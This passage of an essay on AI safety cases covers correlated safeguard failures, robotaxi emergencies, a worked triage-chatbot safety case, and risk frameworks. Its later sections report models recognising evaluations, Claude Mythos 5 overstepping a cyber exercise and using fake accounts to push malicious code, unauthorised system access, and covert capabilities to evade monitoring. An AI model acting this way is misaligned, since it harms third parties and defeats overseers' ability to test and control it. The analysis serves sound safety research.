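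This analysis is exploratory, as Dung and Mai say. It relies on argument rather than measured failures and doesn't estimate how likely each condition is. Two methods that share five unlikely conditions could be safer together than two that share one likely condition. Debate is also still unproven in practice, so it may not provide the protection the comparison assumes.

### Testing and staffing for the worst hour

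Evaluators can look for shared failures by disabling or overloading several parts of a system at once. Srivastava would assume that two safeguards might fail together until such a test shows otherwise. For driverless cars, a test could combine dark traffic lights, a busy remote team and a failing mobile network. Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the December power cut affected mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and warned that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis stalled.

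Legal scholars have proposed that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies, Smart Cities Dive reported. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, one of the scholars, noted that some stalled Waymo cars had blocked others. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company manages each car separately. A simulation of the whole fleet could reveal this problem, which a test of a single car would miss.

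Nobody can test every combination of failures, however. A system with ten parts has 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three. Evaluators have to start with parts that share a power supply, a model, a data source or a team, and they may not know about every such connection.

Spare capacity helps when the part that systems share is a team of people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. That may be enough on an ordinary day, but the number needed in an emergency depends on how many cars request help at once and how long each request takes. Outsiders can't easily check whether there are enough assistants. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a US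 senator's questions disclosed how often remote assistants intervene.

Extra staff are expensive, would be idle most of the time, and can't help cars that lose their connection. A company can instead reduce the number of requests, as Waymo did by telling cars which areas have lost power. But fewer requests also mean fewer human checks, at a time when the streets are unusually disordered. Waymo would need to measure how safely its cars cross dark junctions without confirmation to know whether the shorter queue is worth the lost checks.

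## Building a safety case when the hardest cases carry the highest stakes

Fleet drills, spare staff and staged releases all reduce risk, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers support that decision with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AI companies have begun to adopt the idea. A safety case lets people who didn't build the system check the reasoning, though writing one doesn't make the system safer by itself.

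### Claim, argument, evidence and assumptions

In a safety case, the claim states what is safe, for which use and for how long. The evidence is test results, records of past use and facts about the design. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and the assumptions are what the argument relies on without proof. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, warn that a whole assessment may be invalid if its assumptions fail, yet assessors often don't write them down.

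An average score in a safety case is usually presented as evidence, and using it this way relies on an unwritten assumption. Suppose a health service wants a chatbot to advise adults on how urgently they need care. The developer argues that the chatbot gives acceptable advice in 95% of test cases and that nurses who review its conversations catch 90% of its errors, so only 0.5% of patients get bad advice that nobody corrects. (These numbers are invented.)

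Both figures may be right and still hide the pattern seen with system A and its reviewer. If the assistant wrongly tells people to wait in 20% of emergencies and the nurses miss 60% of those errors, 12% of people with an emergency would get the wrong advice and no correction. If 1% of conversations are emergencies, that is 240 people in 200,000 conversations.

### A triage case, step by step

To build a better case, the developer first sorts conversations into strata by how much harm would follow if the person took bad advice. In R-BED, Srivastava classifies them by the possible harm before any safeguard acts, so an emergency stays in the top stratum however good the nurses are. Otherwise a developer could assume the nurses work well, move emergencies to a lower stratum, and test the system less on them.

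The health service then sets a limit for each stratum before testing, so that the results could not influence what it decides to tolerate. Suppose staff on the existing telephone line, which the assistant would replace, wrongly advise 1% of people with emergencies to wait. The health service decides that the assistant may do so in at most 0.5% of emergencies, half the current rate.

| | Emergencies | Urgent cases | Routine cases |
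|---|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| What counts as a failure | Advice to wait | Advice to wait longer than is safe | Advice to seek urgent care unnecessarily |
| Limit on uncorrected failures | 0.5% | 3% | 10% |

If 2,000 of 200,000 conversations are emergencies, a 0.5% limit on dangerous advice in emergencies still allows ten people to get it. That number is uncomfortable, but at the telephone line's rate it would be 20.

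The next step is to show that the assistant meets each limit. For emergencies, the health service splits the 0.5% limit into two targets. The assistant may fail in at most 2% of emergencies, and the nurses may miss at most 25% of those failures. Multiplying the two percentages to get 0.5% is valid because the 25% refers to the assistant's failures in emergencies, not to its errors in general.

If the assistant passes tests on 149 different emergencies without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 2%. But both targets have to hold at once, and if each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%. Requiring 97.5% confidence in each keeps that combined chance to at most 5%, and raises the number of emergencies the assistant must pass to 183.

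Even 183 tests reveal little about any single condition. If they cover 15 conditions with about 12 cases each, the developer can conclude only that the assistant fails in less than about 26% of cases of a given condition. It might handle every stroke well but often miss asthma attacks, the condition behind most of the failures in the ChatGPT Health test. The developer therefore needs either a reason to believe that no common emergency is much harder than the rest, or more tests of the ones that doctors find hardest to recognise.

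To turn these rates into numbers of people, the developer needs to know how many conversations will be emergencies. If doctors find 20 emergencies in a random sample of 2,000 conversations, the true share could be as high as about 1.5%. The limit of 0.5% would then allow 15 uncorrected failures in six months instead of ten, and the health service would have to decide whether to accept that. The sample should come from a small pilot of the assistant rather than from telephone line records, because people who type their symptoms into a chatbot may be less sure that anything is wrong than people who call.

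The developer also has to measure how often the nurses miss bad advice in emergencies, under their normal workload. An assistant that has just passed 183 tests has produced no failures to show them, so the test cases must come from older versions or from doctors who write plausible bad advice. If the nurses miss 4 of 40 such cases, the upper limit on their miss rate is about 24%, just inside the target.

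That result depends on the current assistant's mistakes being as easy to spot as the ones in the test. They may be harder to spot, since a better model may fail mainly in subtle cases. A correction also has to arrive in time to help. If a nurse notices an untreated heart attack the next morning, the test should count that as a miss.

The case then needs at least one stress scenario. The assistant handles about 1,100 conversations a day, 11 of them emergencies. Suppose a faulty update on a Friday evening makes it advise everyone to wait, the nurses can't keep up with the errors, and no one stops the service for two and a half days. About 27 people with emergencies would get dangerous advice, more than the limit allows for the full six months. An automatic check that sends the assistant a few obvious test emergencies every hour and switches it off if it fails them would probably reduce that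 number to one or none.

Finally, the developer lists what would void the case. A new model or a new language would void the emergency tests, a cut in nurses' hours would void their miss rate, and a rise in emergencies above 1.5% of conversations would void the estimate of total harm. The case also needs an end date, because patients may come to use the assistant differently even if nobody changes it.

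### What fails if only the average is known

A developer who knows only that the assistant is right 95% of the time can define the strata, set the limits and sample the traffic, but the safety case fails because the developer can't show that the assistant meets the limit for emergencies. Emergencies are only 1% of conversations, so the assistant could fail in every one of them and still be right 95% of the time overall.

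The overall failure rate could prove by itself that an assistant meets the 2% target for emergencies only if it were below 0.02%, because emergencies are 1% of cases and every failure could be in one of them. No triage assistant is likely to reach that rate, because doctors themselves disagree about many routine cases. Reducing routine errors doesn't help much either, since an assistant with an overall failure rate of 1% could still fail in every emergency.

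Safeguards can't make up for missing evidence about emergencies if the developer knows only the safeguards' average performance. With no evidence about how the assistant performs in emergencies, keeping uncorrected failures below 0.5% would depend entirely on the nurses, who could miss no more than one failure in 200. Showing that with 97.5% confidence would take about 740 caught failures without a miss.

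### Two ways to turn evidence into a decision

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how likely each route to an accident is and how much harm it would do. It became prominent in the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance of event sequences that could damage a reactor's core. Engineers can divide a power network into generators, transformers and breakers, then combine their known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that this doesn't work for a neural network, which has no comparable parts, may fail in new ways and can change with each update.

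In their version, assessors examine a system's capabilities, its knowledge and the things it can affect. For each hazard, they trace the chain of events that leads to harm. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card, which decision-makers compare with their own criteria for acceptable risk.

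This approach suits cases where failure and severity are correlated, because assessors estimate both for the same chain of events. But the bands are wide. If a failure has a likelihood between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, and a severity between 100 and 1,000, its expected harm could be from 0.01 to 1. Assessors can use a range that wide to decide which of 50 hazards needs attention first, but not to show that an assistant meets a 0.5% limit.

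Srivastava's R-BED gives each claim one of four statuses (supported within stated limits, refuted, unresolved or not applicable) and produces no risk score. A claim about a failure rate counts as supported only if the upper confidence bound on that rate is no higher than a threshold set before the test. Even if the triage assistant passed 100 out of 100 emergency tests, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 3.6% at 97.5% confidence, so the claim that it fails in at most 2% of emergencies would be unresolved.

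Under Srivastava's rule that "unresolved is not safe", an organisation can't fully deploy a system while a claim about severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. It can run the system under restrictions, but only if there is evidence that a safeguard outside the model prevents the harm from reaching people. Offering the assistant to only 5% of patients wouldn't be enough, because fewer people would be exposed but each would face the same danger.

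For high-consequence systems, the rules also require that some evidence come from outside the team that built or runs the system, and that the person who approves deployment neither own the product nor have evaluated it. Safeguards pass through four levels of assurance: their existence is recorded, their design is reviewed, their effectiveness is measured, and an independent party verifies the measurements. A safeguard against severe harm doesn't count until it reaches at least the third level.

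Evidence in R-BED expires. Each result has a review date, a record of the exact system that produced it and a list of the components it depends on. When a component changes, the effect on the result depends on how large the change is and how strongly the result relies on that component. The table applies Srivastava's default rules to changes in the triage assistant's model. The choice of "critical", "relevant" or "peripheral" for each result is illustrative.

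| Evidence | Dependence on the model | Patch | Minor update | Major update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency tests | Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Nurses' miss rate | Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Share of emergencies | Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

After a major update, the emergency tests no longer support the claim, so it becomes unresolved again and the health service has to review its decision to use the assistant. The nurses' miss rate can support existing use until a deadline for retesting, but it can't justify expanding that use. This approach is more practical than repeating every test after every change, but many small patches could add up to a large change without invalidating any evidence. Srivastava leaves each organisation to set a limit on accumulated changes.

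R-BED as a whole remains untested, and Srivastava lists seven hypotheses for others to check. The main worked example, an agent that issues refunds, uses synthetic data. Srivastava also warns that an unsafe system could satisfy every rule if the tests behind the record were poor.

Strict rules can also do harm. The assistant with 100 clean tests might well miss fewer emergencies than the telephone line, in which case keeping it out of use would mean more missed emergencies. R-BED allows exceptions if someone records the reasons, the approver and an expiry date, but an organisation that grants them often will lose much of the protection the rules provide.

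A developer could use PRA to find the claims a safety case needs and R-BED to decide whether the evidence supports them. The two approaches conflict when the possible harm is catastrophic and there is almost no data. PRA lets assessors judge the harm unlikely and proceed, while R-BED would leave the claim unresolved and block full deployment.

### Models that recognise tests

Both approaches rely on tests to show how a system will behave in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes test results weaker evidence of that behaviour. Suppose a model never fails in cases it classifies as tests but fails in 2% of those it classifies as real. If it correctly classifies 95% of tests, its measured failure rate is 0.1%. If it also misclassifies 5% of real cases as tests, its failure rate in use is 1.9%, 19 times the measured rate.

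A clean record is also much weaker evidence. Passing all 183 tests would normally put the failure rate below 2%, but this model believes only about nine of them are real. The same clean record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 40% in cases it believes are real.

The effect is probably worst where the stakes are highest. GPT-5.2 rarely identified replayed conversations as tests, but developers have no real catastrophes to replay, and an invented opportunity to sabotage a laboratory is likely to look artificial. If a model recognises every test in the most severe stratum and always behaves well in tests, a clean result there provides no evidence about real use. Good behaviour in low-stakes work doesn't provide that evidence either if the model behaves differently when it believes its actions will have serious effects.

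In March, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR's main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment.

Later tests of Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, led to a dispute over the same question. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the model to hack into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports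 that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models detecting that they were being evaluated. An improvement from training should carry over to real use, but one that depends on detecting an evaluation may disappear when the stakes are real, and the test results alone aren't enough to tell which occurred.

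A model can also make the opposite mistake and believe a real situation is a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. A model that believes nothing is real may do damage it would otherwise avoid, so developers can't solve the problem by convincing a model that everything is a test.

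Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar or worse severity. Four incidents in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts probably couldn't have included a break-in, because the model needs internet access to break into anyone's system. An automated scan for signs of access flagged fewer than 2% of them for closer review. In AISI's test, where the model did have access, it exceeded its instructions in about a fifth of the 43 runs. With so few runs, the true rate for that exercise could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%.

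Better scores on alignment tests may therefore mean less than they seem to. AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that anyone can yet interpret them with confidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the benchmarks.

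### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

If a model might behave well only because it recognises a test, its developers can try to show that it can't hide bad behaviour from them. Anthropic's safety case for its most capable models relies heavily on this kind of argument.

Anthropic first practised this kind of safety case in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that its models' own actions would contribute to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

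Anthropic did not think its models were behaving worse on average. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in April the company had called Claude Mythos its best-aligned model and also the one likely to pose the greatest alignment-related risk of any so far. The company compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads climbers to more dangerous places. Overall risk can rise even as failures become less frequent, if their severity increases faster than their frequency falls.

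Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had by 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. It considers the danger that a model with extensive access inside an organisation could tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions and make a later catastrophe more likely. The model might, for example, alter the results of safety research, plant weaknesses in code or copy itself to outside computers.

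The report classifies unintended misalignment by whether Anthropic already knows about it and by how widely it occurs. Pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour across many situations, while context-dependent misalignment would appear only in particular ones.

| Misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Would Anthropic prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Low | Likely |
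| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate claim | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | No separate claim | Low | Likely |

This structure is better than a single alignment score because it separates common minor faults from rare severe ones. Each row also needs different evidence. For known misalignment, Anthropic can examine examples and judge how much harm they could do. For pervasive misalignment, it argues that so much testing would have revealed the problem. That argument is weaker for context-dependent misalignment, because the tests may never have included the situation that triggers it.

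Much of the argument depends on the report's first claim, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic uses this term for the ability to intentionally undermine its methods of observing and controlling models. If models lack this ability, finding no sign of severe misalignment is good evidence that there is little of it. But models with this ability might pass the tests, avoid detection in use and defeat the safeguards as well.

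The other claims could therefore fail together. Suppose a catastrophe requires three failures, each with a 5% chance if models can't hide their behaviour and a 50% chance if they can, and the failures are otherwise independent. If there is a 10% chance that models can hide their behaviour, each failure has a 9.5% chance overall. Multiplying the three chances puts the risk of catastrophe at about one in 1,200. The correct figure is about one in 80, roughly 15 times higher, because the ability to hide behaviour makes all three failures more likely. These numbers are illustrative, and Anthropic uses verbal ratings instead.

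The argument that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" has a similar weakness. Anthropic gives four reasons, but rates each as showing only that it is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can justify a stronger conclusion if they are at least partly independent. But two of the four are that earlier models showed no such problem and that the alignment assessment found none in the current ones, and both would fail if models could hide their misalignment.

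Another reason comes from experiments in which Anthropic deliberately trained models to be misaligned. The models misbehaved in obvious ways, which suggests that Anthropic would notice similar behaviour in other models. But misalignment that researchers create on purpose may be easier to spot than misalignment that arises by accident.

For reversible harm, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, some of them where the company could observe them, and that the company would notice at least one and respond. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of being detected, the chance of catching at least one of ten would be 97%. That figure would be far too high if the model could tell which attempts were unlikely to be detected. A high chance of eventual detection also doesn't help if the first successful attempt does irreversible damage, and the report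 covers such threats in a separate argument.

Anthropic lists several of these problems among the report's limitations. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, evaluation awareness might be more common, and models' abilities might change suddenly as they grow. It also warns that some context-dependent misalignment may be both "harder to find and more harmful" than it expects. If so, severity would covary positively with the chance that a test misses the problem.

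The August conclusion also came too early to take account of Anthropic's detailed study of some of the most relevant evidence about one of the two main models. AISI published its findings about Mythos 5 on 4 August, but Anthropic was still planning its own assessment of those transcripts in September and published it in October. Under R-BED's rules, this omission would probably have been enough to leave the claim unresolved.

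### METR's review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the argument on METR's behalf. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk from its July models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because they trusted the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

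Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after receiving Anthropic's feedback.

Limited capability is a sound reason to consider a system safe. A model that can't carry out a complicated act of sabotage won't cause that kind of harm, whatever its aims. This argument limits how severe the harm could be, so evaluators don't need to know how the model would behave when the stakes are real. It depends on accurate capability tests, though, and a model that recognised those tests might deliberately do badly on them.

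The argument also stops working as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Evidence that a model lacks some ability can't support a claim about a more capable successor, so developers need to test again or rely on other evidence.

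An assessor using PRA could record METR's conclusion as a low likelihood with high uncertainty and compare that with a tolerance. Under R-BED, the claim would remain unresolved because nobody can support the best guess with confidence, and full deployment would have to wait. The health service can settle such a disagreement about a triage assistant by running more tests, but more tests of the same kind wouldn't settle it for a model that may recognise them.

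### OpenAI's safety cases

The incidents with Claude models happened during testing, so a safety case that begins when a product launches can come too late. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because models behave in new and complex ways as they reach new levels of capability.

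OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company has begun to use safety cases. A model must pass one review before staff can use it outside research and another before public release. These reviews fall where the stakes change. During research, the main concern is whether the model can escape its test environment. Staff may then give it access to company systems, and after release it reaches a far larger and more varied group of people. Evidence from one stage can support the safety case for the next only if the developer shows that it still applies.

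The assumptions behind a safety case can fail. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. This removes one route to harm during training, but many of the tasks people want agents to do require internet access after release.

Outsiders can judge a safety case only if they can see the evidence. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards if they must rely on companies' opaque judgement. METR's review of Anthropic's report supports this concern. After seeing examples the company had withheld from the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
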